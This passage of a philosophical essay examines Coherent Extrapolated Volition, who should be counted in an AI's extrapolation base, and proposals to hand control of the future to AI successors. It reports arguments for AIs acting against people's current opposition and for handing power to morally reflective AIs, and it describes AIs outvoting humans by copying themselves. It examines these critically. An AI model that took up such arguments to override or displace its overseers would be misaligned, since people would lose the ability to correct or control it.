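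The weighting rules in the main part of the 2004 paper make an irreversible handover even harder. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI extrapolates 100 people and finds that 55 weakly favour a permanent handover, 30 strongly oppose it and 15 are unpredictable.

| View | People | Weight of each wish | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly favour an irreversible handover | 55 | 0.2 | 11 |
| Strongly oppose it | 30 | 0.9 | 27 |
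| Unpredictable | 15 | None assigned | None |

CEV would not hand over control, even though most people favour doing so. Even if all 15 unpredictable people favoured the handover with a full weight of 1, the total in favour would be only 26, too little to change the result. The 55 could outweigh the opposition by themselves only if each of their wishes had a weight of more than 0.49. That might still be too little, because Yudkowsky wants blocking an outcome to be easier than bringing it about. If support had to be twice as strong as opposition, each wish would need a weight of at least 0.98, which would make it a strong preference.

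This result depends on the weighting rules, many of which Yudkowsky takes back later in the paper. In a simple majority vote, the 55 would win even if all 15 unpredictable people voted against them. So the same wishes could lead CEV to refuse an irreversible handover or to carry one out, depending on a rule the programmers choose before they know what the outcome will be.

A temporary handover might be easier to agree on. If the 30 object mainly to permanence, they might only weakly oppose letting successors govern one uninhabited star system for 50 years. If each objection had a weight of 0.2, the opposition would total 6, against 11 in favour. Whether that margin is enough depends on the rules, but a trial would give people some evidence about how successors behave.

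CEV could also rule out a handover permanently. Yudkowsky suggests that the bill of rights he expects it to produce might bind every later system, even if people change their minds. A permanent right to human control would protect people from a rash decision, but it would also take the decision away from their descendants, who might know much more about the possible successors.

### Would CEV itself disempower people?

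One aim of the 2004 paper is to "keep humankind ultimately in charge of its own destiny". Yudkowsky sees an advantage of CEV in that humanity never turns its destiny over to an external god, even a humane one. He adds that such a god would still be better than death, and he keeps the idea in reserve in case CEV doesn't work. Like the AI company employee, he therefore ranks rule by a benevolent AI above extinction, but he ranks it below a future shaped by people's own wishes.

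In the paper, Yudkowsky answers a question from Samantha Atkins, who doubts that CEV is so different from an external god. She says it would be an alien "gift" that fixes what humanity cannot, and asks why people should not improve themselves instead. Yudkowsky replies that CEV would give humanity a breathing space to grow up. He would call this a case of humanity solving its own problems, at least on a very abstract level, because CEV's programmers and donors would be human and would intend it to fix things.

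That answer is too broad, because it would also cover a dictatorship. If a few people set up a machine to rule everyone else for their own good, humans would have intended the result, but most of them would have had no say. CEV does better because it gives everyone's wishes some influence. But it relies on what people would want under conditions that never actually occur. Yudkowsky admits that until people can vote directly, a particular choice CEV makes might not match any intention an actual person ever formed.

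This could still disempower people. Suppose 90 per cent of people campaign against an AI's decision, and the AI correctly predicts that they would approve after another 20 years of thought. If it goes ahead, their actual opposition has had little effect, even though the AI is following a better-informed version of their wishes. Pettit would probably call this domination, because people would have no court or election in which to challenge the decision. If the AI also kept its reasoning secret, they could not tell whether it had extrapolated their wishes correctly.

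How much the loss of control matters depends on how much the AI decides. In the version Yudkowsky calls a Nice Place to Live, the AI would choose a few universal background rules and leave the details of individual lives alone. These rules would work like laws of nature, not legal regulations. Ageing, for example, is a background rule of the present world, and people might choose a different one. Yudkowsky wants the rules to be few enough for everyone to learn and clear enough to predict and use. People could still found cities, start religions and explore space, so they would lose control of the rules but keep many of the decisions that shape civilisation.

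He also expects CEV to give way to direct voting. In his view, direct voting is a bad idea only because what people decide can differ so much from what they would want on reflection. As they become wiser and better informed, the difference shrinks, and their votes can determine what the AI does. He likes that this needs no special clause, since it should happen because the AI is following their volition. If it works, the disempowerment would be temporary, like that of children under their parents.

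Whether it would work is less certain. If people's votes take effect only when they match what the AI predicts they would want, it is hard to see what the votes add, since agreeing with the AI gives people no power to overrule it. The test is whether the votes count when well-informed people think carefully and still disagree with the AI. Yudkowsky could answer that the AI should then revise its extrapolation, because a careful decision by well-informed people is strong evidence of what they want. That would give the vote force, but only if the AI accepted the evidence.

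People might also never catch up with their extrapolated selves. If the AI always extrapolates them a century ahead, they will still be a century behind after a century of growth. Arbital's later version widens the gap because it uses what people would want if they knew everything the AI knew, and the AI would keep learning too. A fixed date for the switch would solve this problem, but people might not be ready by then. They could instead agree in advance on a test of readiness that they could check for themselves, though Yudkowsky would probably regard this as a special rule that the programmers had no right to impose.

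People's extrapolated wish might be to govern themselves at once. Many people would rather make their own mistakes than have a machine prevent them, and they might feel the same after a great deal of reflection. In that case, the AI would help with a few emergencies and hand power back. So CEV need not disempower people for long, but guaranteeing this in advance would take the decision away from them.

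### The same world by accident

Suppose an AI follows CEV and builds a world of varied, happy minds, with humans living well among them. Another AI has strange goals that nobody chose, and by luck it builds exactly the same world. One option in the prediction market resembles the second case. In that option, the strange motivations inside an unalignable AI lead to a universe of cheerful conscious life and an okay outcome for existing humans. After July 2025, traders at one point gave this option about 3 per cent. That figure is the probability that this option is the explanation *if* the outcome is okay, so its overall probability would be lower. For example, if an okay outcome had a 50 per cent chance, the overall probability would be 1.5 per cent.

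Judged only by what they contain, the two worlds are equally good. They differ in what would happen if people changed their minds. A friend who knows your tastes might cook exactly the dinner you want, and a restaurant might deliver the same dinner by mistake. If you then become a vegetarian, only the friend will adjust. Similarly, if people came to care about something new, the first AI would respond, while the second would keep pursuing its original goals, whether or not they still matched what people wanted.

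Some people would see a difference even if nobody ever changed their mind, because they want humanity to decide its own future. CEV can take account of this, since Yudkowsky hopes it will preserve self-reliance. If people would still want to decide their own future after reflection, the accidental world scores lower on the yardstick because it lacks something they value. Otherwise it scores the same, and anyone who still insisted on human control would be in Alice's position, disagreeing with everyone else's considered view.

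The authorship that CEV gives humanity is also easy to exaggerate, because having human makers isn't enough to make an AI humanity's work. Yudkowsky describes a CEV as something that humans conceived and built and that "sorta reflects humanity", but the same could be true of an unaligned AI that had learned from human writing. Lavazza and Vilaça already use that kind of link to call an AI that destroyed humanity its "super-successor". CEV has a better claim than such an AI to be humanity's work because people's wishes would cause its choices and could change them.

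### Letting morality decide

An AI that follows CEV is guided by what people would want. In his book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom also considers AIs that would be guided by morality itself. Under his moral rightness proposal, the AI works out what is objectively right, which people have so far failed to do, and then does it. Under his moral permissibility proposal, the AI follows humanity's CEV unless that would be morally impermissible.

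These alternatives differ from CEV only if morality could require something that people would reject after hearing every argument. Yudkowsky points out that CEV would adopt any moral argument that would convince everyone who listened with an open mind. On Arbital's theory, no act could be right for a person whose extrapolated wishes were against it. But someone who thinks that moral truth is independent of human psychology must accept that people might resist it forever. They also have to hope that such a truth exists. Haggstrom (2014), in *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, is inclined to think that it does not, and suggests telling the AI to shut down, or do something harmless, if it finds no objective morality.

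Hedonistic utilitarianism holds that an act is right only if no other available act would produce a greater balance of pleasure over suffering. Bostrom thinks that if this theory is true, the AI might turn the accessible universe into "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. Human brains are not the most efficient way to produce pleasure, so everyone would probably die.

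The permissibility proposal would not save people, because on this theory only the best act is permissible. It helps only if morality leaves some choices open. If morality forbids killing people against their will but lets them decide whether to have successors, the AI would protect their lives and follow their CEV on the choices left to them.

Haggstrom adds that every sentient life may contain more suffering than pleasure, and that people may have evolved to overestimate how happy they are. The best possible total would then be zero, so the AI would try to exterminate every sentient being.

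Bostrom suggests a compromise in which the hedonium AI gets almost the whole accessible universe but leaves a small preserve, perhaps the Milky Way, where humans and animals could thrive for billions of years and develop into something greater. About a hundred billion other galaxies would still produce as much pleasure as possible. He says he would be inclined to prefer this. He accepts that it means not always putting morality first, but thinks it is consistent with giving morality great weight.

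Haggstrom shares the preference but disagrees with Bostrom. He argues that what happens in the other galaxies is irrelevant because the decision affects only the Milky Way, where it might mean choosing 10^24 thriving beings over 10^45 even happier ones. He compares Bostrom's reasoning to excusing a murder because more than 7 billion other people are still alive.

Both descriptions of the loss are accurate. If each of a hundred billion galaxies could hold 10^45 happy minds, keeping one galaxy for humans would give up a hundred-billionth of the total, which sounds negligible but is about 10^45 minds. A hedonistic utilitarian has to count those minds, so if hedonistic utilitarianism is true, Haggstrom is right that the preserve would be an enormous wrong. People who think they have a right not to be killed can defend the preserve much more easily, but they do so by rejecting the theory that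 made it necessary.

The preserve would also need someone to enforce it. An AI that pursued only objective morality would have every reason to convert the Milky Way too, so its makers would have to build in a lasting exception before they switched it on. Anyone who wants the preserve therefore wants humans to overrule morality, as the AI understands it, on at least one question.

An exception made for humans would not bind a stronger civilisation from elsewhere. In the draft paper *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) suggests that there may be a "cosmic host" whose preferences or agreements create norms that an AI from Earth ought to follow. He thinks it may be objectionable and unwise to care only about humans and other life on Earth, or to insist on our own norms at all costs. He compares caring only about life on Earth to one person's selfishness. Nobody has observed such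 a host, so the argument is highly speculative. A CEV would follow the host's norms only if people, on reflection, would want it to. Prudence alone might persuade them if they expected to meet a much stronger civilisation.

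## Whose wishes to extrapolate, and whether they would agree

CEV's extrapolation base, the set of beings whose wishes the AI idealises and combines, contains only the humans alive when the AI starts. Any other being, such as an alien, a chimpanzee or a conscious AI, can influence the future only if those humans would want it to.

### Why start with living humans?

In the 2004 paper, Yudkowsky starts with the billions of people who exist and lets the majority of their extrapolated wishes decide whether the next version extends citizenship to chimpanzees. The group whose wishes are extrapolated can therefore grow, but only if most of its existing members would agree.

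Yudkowsky wanted a rule that would give nobody a reason to fight over the AI. Anyone may advise the programmers, but they delete the adviser's name from the advice before reading it, so a man who thinks he should own the world cannot recommend himself. Yudkowsky also asks what he would tell al-Qaeda terrorists who were clever enough to build a superintelligence and sincerely afraid of ruining the future. Neither side could persuade the other to adopt its values, but each could advise the other to distrust its present opinions and extrapolate everyone's wishes.

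This is a good argument for a broad base, but it doesn't show that the base should include only humans. If the programmers deleted the adviser's species as well as name, advice to count all humans would look as self-serving as advice to count the adviser.

Arbital considers several other groups.

| Group | In the base? | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Other mammals | No | People may be wrong about their moral importance, their extrapolated wishes might be very strange, and they have no part in the bargain |
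| Thinking beings elsewhere in the universe | No | Their wishes might be as alien as a parasitic wasp's, and they cannot withdraw their support |
| The dead | No | They cannot object, and the living can choose to include them |
| Infants, isolated tribes and frozen people whom medicine might revive | Yes | They will live in the future, their relatives might object, and ignoring them seems callous |
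| Only the people who contributed to the project | No | Everyone else would have reason to see it as a grab for power |

Arbital admits that the worries about error and strange wishes would also justify leaving out every human except the contributors. Its case for excluding animals therefore depends mostly on bargaining. Animals don't fund the project and can't stop it, so people who care about animals must use some of their own influence to protect them. Arbital expects even a small group to succeed, because few people would gain much from hurting animals once they had a superintelligence.

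But infants and isolated tribes have no bargaining power either. Arbital includes them largely out of decency, which seems to apply to animals and conscious AIs too, since they will have to live in this future. One commenter doubts that there is an obvious choice of whom to include. A rich person might want to weight people by their present influence, a traditionalist might include everyone who has ever lived, and a parent of many children might include future generations.

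### Counting every sentient being

Adrià Moret's *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning* proposes Sentientist CEV. The AI would try to do what all the present and future sentient beings it could affect would agree they wanted if they had much longer to think under better conditions. Moret would include anything with a non-negligible chance of being sentient. He thinks the programmers have to decide whom to include, because an AI can't extrapolate wishes until it has been given a set of beings whose wishes count.

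Moret asks readers to imagine a CEV that extrapolated only the wishes of men, or only those of the chief executive of the company that built it. The result might be fine, because the chief executive might come to care about everyone after enough thought, but most people would still refuse to take that chance. Moret argues that CEV exposes animals and digital minds to a greater risk of the same kind, because people tend to care less about other species than about one another. His main evidence is factory farming. If men had treated everyone else as people treat farm animals, we would have even more reason to fear a CEV that consulted only men.

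The worst outcome he fears is suffering on a scale far beyond anything in history. People who love nature might spread wildlife to other planets, although suffering may outweigh happiness in most wild animals' lives. An AI might simulate human history in enough detail to create people and animals who suffer through it again, and some people might want cruel simulations for entertainment. Digital victims would be easier to copy than humans and less able to resist, and their pain might be harder to recognise.

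Because so many minds could suffer, even a small risk would matter. If CEV had a 1 per cent chance of producing 10^15 miserable lives, the expected number would be 10^13, more than a thousand times the number of humans alive today. The 1 per cent is invented, and Moret has no way to measure the real probability. Someone who expects people to become much kinder on reflection would choose a lower number.

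To extrapolate a squirrel's wishes, the AI would model the squirrel's mind and work out what the squirrel would want if it could reason and knew more. The real squirrel would stay as it is. Moret admits that nobody knows what the result would be, but points out that humans can't work out their own extrapolated wishes either.

The comparison leaves out that humans can give the AI some idea of how to improve them. A man might hope to become less hateful, but a squirrel presumably has no opinion about what a wiser squirrel would be like, so the programmers would have to supply most of the direction themselves. Yudkowsky noticed a similar problem with babies. A six-month-old has no plan to become an ordinary adult, so an AI that followed only the baby's own mind might produce an extremely capable infant instead.

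An animal's wish not to be in agony needs very little extrapolation, and Moret relies mainly on this wish to answer the objection about predators. A lion's extrapolated self might want a universe full of hunting, but the wishes of its prey would be extrapolated too. The wish to escape extreme suffering is probably the strongest that any being can have, and in a cosmic disaster vast numbers of victims would have it.

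That answer covers wishes that create victims, but not harmless wishes that waste the future. Suppose 8 billion humans and 8 trillion animals each had one vote, and the animals' extrapolated selves wanted every galaxy filled with empty burrows. Humans would have about 0.1 per cent of the votes, and there would be no victims to object. A more cautious proposal would protect animals from suffering without giving them an equal say in how the galaxies are used.

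Moret also considers the objection that Sentientist CEV is undemocratic, since most people would probably vote against it. He replies that everyone a decision affects has a claim to be heard, and that if earlier societies had decided by popular opinion whose wishes to extrapolate, they would have left out many powerless humans.

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy also objects that extrapolation would replace people with enhanced strangers. Moret answers that the AI would enhance only its models of people. He doubts that those wiser models would want to kill everyone and start again, and says nobody seriously defends that view. He dismisses that view too quickly, since Shiller argues for replacing humanity, though without killing anyone, and Bostrom takes seriously the possibility that hedonistic utilitarianism would require an AI to convert everyone into hedonium.

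Moret is unsure whether anyone should try to build his version. An AI that valued digital minds might create enormous numbers of them and then misjudge how much they suffered. A reversed sign in its goal could make it pursue the opposite of what every sentient being wants. Trying to impose the proposal on people who prefer ordinary CEV could also provoke a backlash that left animals worse off.

### Manufactured votes

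Counting digital minds equally brings back the problem that AIs could outvote humans by copying themselves. If an AI and its copies doubled in number every day, they would outnumber living humans after 33 days. A company with enough computers could fill them with minds that shared its opinions just before the count.

Moret discusses the related danger that an AI required to satisfy everyone who would exist after it acted could create trillions of digital minds with very simple wishes and satisfy those. He proposes that the AI follow only the wishes of beings who exist when it makes each decision. New minds' wishes would count once they existed, but the beings who already existed would decide whether to create them, knowing that the newcomers would also have a say.

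This prevents the AI from choosing its own voters, but a majority of members could still add voters who agree with them. Suppose 55 of 100 members support a plan and agree to create 100 new minds that also support it. They now have 155 votes out of 200, or 77.5 per cent. After 800 more, they have 955 out of 1,000. Moret expects the extrapolated members to be too wise to let worthless minds take over, but this majority would be creating the minds deliberately. Requiring a 90 per cent majority to create minds would make this harder, but if the rule also covered admitting existing minds, 11 per cent of members could keep deserving ones out forever.

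Another solution is to give each family of copies one vote, so that a million copies of a mind would share a single vote. But each copy would still need its own protection from torture, because each could suffer. It would also be hard to say when copies had become different enough to count separately, and a manufacturer could get more votes by making small changes to each copy.

Yudkowsky's base is much harder to manipulate because it takes nine months to make a human and the base closes when the AI starts. But it avoids the copying problem by excluding every AI, including any that are already conscious. A cut-off date before anyone announced the rule could include existing AIs without rewarding people for copying them. AIs created later would still depend on the goodwill of those in the base, as animals do under ordinary CEV.

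### Would people agree on reflection?

The choice of base matters only if its members' extrapolated wishes would differ. If everyone's extrapolated wishes were the same, an AI could consult just the chief executive and get the right answer. Similarly, Bensinger's habit of asking what his own extrapolated self would think is a good guide to humanity's CEV only if his extrapolated wishes match everyone else's.

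Arbital argues that almost everyone would want to avoid being turned into paperclips, but that people might never agree on pizza toppings, so the AI should prevent the first and not intervene in the second. Even if someone's tastes are inconsistent, so that they prefer onions to pineapple, pineapple to mushrooms and mushrooms to onions, the AI can still help by making sure that their pizza isn't poisoned. According to Arbital, a method of extrapolation that found no agreement even about paperclips would be suspect. But it also warns against trying a dozen methods until one passes this test, because that method would probably just have the best-hidden flaws.

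Disagreements about humanity's successors and distant galaxies matter much more than disagreements about pizza, and it is much less obvious that reflection would settle them. *Time to think about ASI constitutions* calls CEV's assumptions about convergence and coherence "rather strong".

In *An even deeper atheism* (January 2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked why reflective humans would agree with one another if reflective AIs would not agree with us. One argument for fearing an AI with slightly wrong values is that two standards can match in ordinary cases and diverge in extreme ones. For example, tall people tend to be better at basketball, but the tallest person in the world is probably not the best player. This argument could also apply to two people whose values differ slightly, since nothing in it is specific to AIs.

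Carlsmith has friends who would accept one blissful experience repeated forever, or a life inside a machine that simulates experiences, both of which Yudkowsky uses as examples of futures that have lost their value. If these friends still held their views after reflection, Yudkowsky would have to regard them much as he regards paperclip maximisers. Classical utilitarians and people who care only about reducing suffering agree on much in everyday life, but given unlimited power, the utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss and the others might leave it empty. Carlsmith quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares such views to train lines around San Francisco that share the same stations for a while and end up in different cities.

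He also questions the reasons for expecting AIs to drift away from human values. Soares expects the first powerful AIs to be a tangle of conflicting drives, and thinks their eventual goals will depend on how they resolve those conflicts, but human minds are like that too. Yudkowsky points out that reality corrects false beliefs but not bad goals. If you are wrong about whether a bridge will hold, it may collapse under you, but no similar accident corrects a wish for paperclips. If there are no moral facts, nothing similar corrects human goals either.

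Humans start much closer to each other than to AIs, because they have similar bodies, genes and ways of growing up. Carlsmith accepts this but asks how close they need to be. He calls the claim that people would converge convenient and, so far, undefended. Similar minds can also want incompatible things. If Bob wants the best for Bob and Sally wants the best for Sally, they have the same kind of motive but disagree about who should get the galaxy.

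If people's extrapolated wishes diverged strongly, the contrast between human and AI control would be weaker. Suppose Alice scores possible futures by the values she would hold on reflection, and the future she would create herself scores 100.

| How far people diverge on reflection | Another human in charge | An unaligned AI in charge | Alice's gain from human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardly at all | 95 | 1 | 94 |
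| Partly | 40 | 1 | 39 |
| Almost completely | 2 | 1 | 1 |

If people diverge almost completely, Alice should fear almost everyone. She might even fear her own future self, since reading a book could change her values slightly. Carlsmith doesn't accept this conclusion and treats it as a reason to question the assumptions behind it. He mentions researcher Katja Grace's point that a human face without a nose would look completely wrong, but programs that learn to draw faces almost never leave the nose out. Learning may therefore produce mostly harmless errors, which would make both other people and AIs less frightening.

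The contrast would remain even if people's values diverged almost completely. The scores measure only how well a future fits Alice's values. They leave out whether she survives, and another human is probably more likely than an unaligned AI to let her live. Carlsmith thinks many humans would do far better than a paperclip-maximizing AI on both counts.

Humans could also keep control without one human ruling everyone else. Carlsmith suggests that the problem is partly about the balance of power. People have never all had the same values, and they have lived together partly because elections, courts and rivals stop anyone from ruling everything. But a balance of power protects only those with enough power to take part. Even if all humans were dead, several AIs could keep one another in check while each pursued a different worthless goal.

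One commenter objects that if adding powerful beings with different values were always bad for you, population growth would be bad for you too, yet life is probably no worse with 8 billion people than with 800 million. The comparison is reasonable for AIs that trade and live as part of society, but the commenter accepts that it could fail if the AIs were warlike or united against humans.

### How 1 per cent could take the future

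If people disagree about how to use the galaxies, CEV needs a way to combine their wishes. Cederborg's objection, described earlier, is that bargaining gives a cruel minority enormous power if a dictator is chosen by lottery when talks fail. In his example, 1 per cent of people really want hell for everyone else, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. If an empty universe is worth 0 and heaven is worth 1, the lottery is worth −0.01 to the others, so they might give up every galaxy to avoid it.

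More generally, if a fraction *p* of people want hell and hell is *k* times as bad as heaven is good, the lottery is worth (1 − *p*) − *pk* to everyone else. This value is negative when *p* is more than 1/(*k* + 1).

| How bad hell is, compared with how good heaven is | Size of minority that makes the lottery worse than nothing |
|---|---|
| Equally bad | More than 50% |
| 10 times | More than 9.1% |
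| 100 times | More than 0.99% |
| 1,000 times | More than 0.1% |
| 1 million times | More than 0.0001%, or about 8,000 people out of 8 billion |

If someone could create digital minds to gain votes, they could also create a cruel minority. About 81 million cruel digital minds would make up 1 per cent of an extrapolation base that also included 8 billion humans.

The majority would not necessarily lose everything. Any deal worth more than −0.01 to them beats the lottery, and how much they get depends on the bargaining rule. If they got half of the possible gain, they would end up with about 0.5, which still means giving up half of the future's value to appease 1 per cent of the population.

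Yudkowsky accepted Cederborg's point in 2023, calling it more than enough reason not to start from a random dictator. He added that CEV probably wasn't a good thing for people of ordinary human intelligence to attempt anyway, even with a long time to think about it.

The objection is to the fallback, and programmers could choose a different one. If failed talks left the universe empty, the minority could not threaten anyone with hell. Everyone could still threaten to block a deal, though, and any stubborn group might demand large concessions in return for its agreement.

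Giving each person an equal share of the universe would not solve the problem. If the cruel 1 per cent used their share to make others suffer, and each unit of resources did 100 times as much harm as it could do good, the total would again be −0.01. A safe fallback has to limit what people may do to one another as well as how much each person controls.

That would mean writing at least one right into the AI in advance, which Yudkowsky refused to do in 2004. The programmers could not avoid this by ignoring small groups with intense wishes, because Arbital's account relies on such a group to protect animals. They would have to treat a strong wish to prevent suffering differently from a strong wish to cause it.

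### Handing decisions to AIs that do philosophy

Some people would rather have AIs work out what is right than combine human wishes. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (June 2026) argues that AIs should eventually make most high-stakes decisions and keep revising their values as they reflect. He says he prefers Faggella's "worthy successor" to an "eternal hominid kingdom". He wrote this personal essay as a visiting scholar at Forethought.

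He thinks AIs could be more virtuous, more intelligent and much faster at making decisions than people. He would hand over control only after AIs were aligned, consistent and good at philosophy, and had proved themselves on smaller jobs such as running a company.

Much of his case rests on guesses about value. He guesses that a world run by a compromise between reasonable moral theories would have less than 10 per cent of the value of the best world, and that a world with no moral guidance would have less than 10 per cent of the compromise world's value. He expects humans to produce the unguided world, because few people act on demanding moral arguments, even ones they believe. On these guesses, human control would achieve less than 1 per cent of the value of the best world. Someone who thinks a free and happy human civilisation would achieve half has much less reason to hand over control.

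Bentham's Bulldog particularly fears an AI that permanently enforces present human values. Arbital makes a similar point about the ancient Greeks, who might have told an AI to maximise glorious deaths in battle. Almost every past society did terrible things that it considered normal, and Bentham's Bulldog doubts that ours is an exception. His main example is wild animal suffering, which most people have never thought about. He expects values that nobody locks in to drift towards whatever spreads most easily, so even people who love present values can't expect to keep them.

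Humans could instead reflect with AI advisers and make the final decisions themselves. He thinks this would be useful for a while, but that people would ignore the advice they most needed. He compares it to giving a beginner a veto over the moves of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. But chess players agree on what winning means and anyone can check who won, whereas people and AIs might disagree about what a good future is and have no comparable way to settle it.

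He answers the objection that a handover would disenfranchise humans by arguing that almost all future sentient beings will probably be digital, so keeping power with humans would exclude far more beings than a handover would. One of his preferred routes is to give digital minds political rights. They could be so numerous that they would eventually make nearly all the decisions, though humans might keep control of the Solar System. He also suspects that democracy matters mainly because of the decisions it produces. Even if it matters in itself, he thinks billions of beings could benefit for every human who lost their say.

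This reply assumes that somebody has already created the digital majority. He says that in a world with very many digital minds, the only way to prevent a handover is to disenfranchise them, but people could instead limit how many they create. Under his proposal, people could also manufacture votes by creating more digital minds. Tightly regulating the creation of powerful AIs, as he suggests, would help, but the regulators would then be choosing most of the electorate.

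He also considers the worry that AIs might reach moral conclusions that people hate. He says that if you would want something after thinking more carefully, you have a reason to want it now, just as you have a reason not to drink a glass of poison that you believe is water. But the drinker already wants to live, and learning about the poison helps them stay alive. An alien moral conclusion might not serve anything that a person now cares about.

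If there are no moral truths, he would have the AIs follow a parliament of the theories people would hold after ideal reflection. The parliament might be 50 per cent total utilitarians, 30 per cent supporters of a person-affecting view and 20 per cent of a critical-level view. It would have the same problems as CEV. People might not settle on a few theories, and the parliament would need a fallback that a cruel minority could not exploit.

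It would also be hard to tell whether the AIs were good at philosophy. He suggests asking professional philosophers and designing tests, but he also wants the AIs to reach some conclusions that no human holds. A philosopher assessing such a conclusion might not be able to tell a discovery from a mistake. To guard against a power grab, he suggests that governments require AIs from several companies to agree on a plan before receiving power. Agreement would be weaker evidence if the companies had trained their AIs on much the same material, because the AIs might share errors.

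If the handover happens early, he would like a legal process through which humans could take power back. This conflicts with one of his main reasons for handing over power, that AIs could make morally necessary decisions that most people oppose. If the AIs began to reshape nature to reduce wild animals' suffering, people might use the process to stop them. Without a working process, people would have to rely on the AIs to notice and correct their own moral mistakes.

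## Weighing certainty against the number of good outcomes

Some people would accept only a future that humans control, because they are fairly sure it could be good. Others would also accept a future run by successors, which gives them more ways to succeed, but they are less sure how good such a future would be. To choose between these views, we need to know how likely each outcome is, how good the doubtful ones might be, and whether people can delay the decision until they know more.

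### Renaming an outcome and changing its odds

An invented example with three outcomes shows the trade-off. In A, humans control the future and it goes well, which has a value of 1. In D, humans are disempowered but varied sentient life exists, which has an unknown value *v*. In X, nothing is sentient and the value is 0. Policy 1 is to accept nothing less than human control. Policy 2 is to put more effort into making sure that any successors are sentient, and less into keeping control.

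| | A: humans in control | D: humans disempowered, varied sentience | X: nothing sentient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 1 | *v* | 0 |
| Chance under policy 1 | 30% | 10% | 60% |
| Chance under policy 2 | 10% | 70% | 20% |

A forecaster whose government follows policy 1 might count only A as good and so put the chance of a good future at 30 per cent. If she then decides that D is good too, her figure rises to 40 per cent, but nobody is any safer, because she has only changed what she calls good.

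Switching from policy 1 to policy 2 changes how likely the outcomes are. It lowers the chance of a good future from 30 to 10 per cent if only A counts as good, but raises it from 40 to 80 per cent if D counts as well. Comparing 30 per cent under policy 1 with 80 per cent under policy 2 changes both the policy and the definition of a good future, which makes policy 2 look better than it is.

The same problem can affect Soares's scale of futures. In a discussion of his essay *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future*, a reader asks which definition of value to use, and another replies that readers should use their own. Two readers who do so could agree on everything that might happen and still report very different chances of utopia.

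The forecaster may have had a good reason to change her mind, such as new evidence that AIs can be happy. But she should say how much better she thinks D is. A future barely worth having and a future nearly as good as A could both count as "good", but they would justify taking very different risks.

### What different rules recommend

The expected value of a policy is the average value of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. It is 0.3 + 0.1*v* for policy 1 and 0.1 + 0.7*v* for policy 2, so policy 2 is better only if *v* is more than 1/3. Policy 2 moves 40 percentage points of probability from X to D, which is a gain if *v* is positive, but it also moves 20 points from A to D, which is a loss if *v* is less than 1.

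Nobody knows *v*, so suppose it has a 70 per cent chance of being 0.6 and is otherwise 0. Its average is then 0.42, and policy 2 scores higher than policy 1, at 0.394 to 0.342. Now suppose there is also a 10 per cent chance that D is full of suffering and worth −1, which leaves a 20 per cent chance that it is worth 0. The average falls to 0.32, and policy 1 scores higher, at 0.332 to 0.324. The small chance of a terrible future reverses the decision, even though the most likely value of D is still 0.6.

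The result changes once the chance of the terrible future passes about 8.7 per cent. Nobody can estimate the chance of suffering AIs that precisely, so someone who decides by expected value should not be very confident in either policy.

Other rules give different answers.

| Rule | If D is worth 0.6 or 0 | If D might also be worth −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest expected value | Policy 2 (0.394 against 0.342) | Policy 1 (0.332 against 0.324) |
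| Best chance of an acceptable outcome, if 0.6 is acceptable | Policy 2 (59% against 37%) | Policy 2 (59% against 37%) |
| Best chance of an acceptable outcome, if only A is acceptable | Policy 1 (30% against 10%) | Policy 1 (30% against 10%) |
| Lowest chance of the worst result | Policy 2 (41% against 63%) | Policy 1 (1% against 7%) |

The last rule is an extreme form of risk aversion, which gives bad results more weight than their probability would justify. If the worst result is an empty universe, caution favours policy 2, because policy 1 is more likely to lead to that result. People often treat caution as a reason to keep humans in charge, but it favours policy 1 only if successors could create something worse than an empty universe.

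### Maxipok and the futures in between

Under Bostrom's maxipok rule, people trying to do good impartially should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves explains that focusing on such risks is appealing because the catastrophes are so large that even a tiny reduction in their probability could have enormous expected value.

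It is unclear whether D would be an OK outcome, and the table shows that the recommendation depends on the answer. Bostrom's definition of existential risk refers to "Earth-originating intelligent life", which could include AI successors, so the end of human control is not automatically an existential catastrophe. But people can disagree about whether a future worth 0.6 has lost enough potential to count as one. Such a future would easily pass the 20 per cent threshold for value in Yudkowsky's prediction market.

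Maxipok also gives no weight to differences among acceptable futures or among unacceptable ones. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) describes a hypothetical world government that would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism from 1 per cent to 0, but would make every later period of civilisation 5 per cent worse by reducing diversity and locking in more authoritarian control. If a future with neither extinction nor this government is worth 1, the expected value is 0.99 without the government and 0.95 with it, yet maxipok favours the government.

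The paper separates the two effects of such a choice. Let *P* be the chance of avoiding catastrophe and *K* the average value of the future if people avoid it. If an action changes these from *P*₀ and *K*₀ to *P*₁ and *K*₁, the change in expected value is:

(*P*₁ − *P*₀)*K*₀ + *P*₁(*K*₁ − *K*₀)

The first part comes from making catastrophe less likely and the second from changing how good the surviving futures are. For the world government, the two parts are 0.01 and −0.05.

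If D does not count as a catastrophe and *v* averages 0.42, switching from policy 1 to policy 2 doubles the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 40 to 80 per cent, which adds 0.342 to the expected value. But the average value of the surviving futures falls from 0.855 to about 0.49, which subtracts 0.29. The net gain is only 0.052, although someone who looked only at the chance of avoiding catastrophe would think policy 2 was twice as good.

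Maxipok would be a good guide if every future were either nearly worthless or nearly perfect, a claim that *Beyond Existential Risk* calls Dichotomy. If D had a 42 per cent chance of being worth 1 and were otherwise worth 0, policy 2 would have a 39.4 per cent chance of an OK outcome and an expected value of 0.394. Maximising the chance of an OK outcome would then lead to the same choice as maximising expected value.

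Bostrom has suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations would improve until they approached the best possible one. Successors who started out decent would end up near 1. *Beyond Existential Risk* doubts this, because an immortal dictator could learn what was morally valuable and not care, or avoid moral arguments so as not to be persuaded. Very rich people might run out of selfish things to buy and spend the rest of their wealth on doing good, but some selfish wishes have no limit. Someone could want to collect galaxies as others collect stamps, and a religious believer could want to use them to build endless temples.

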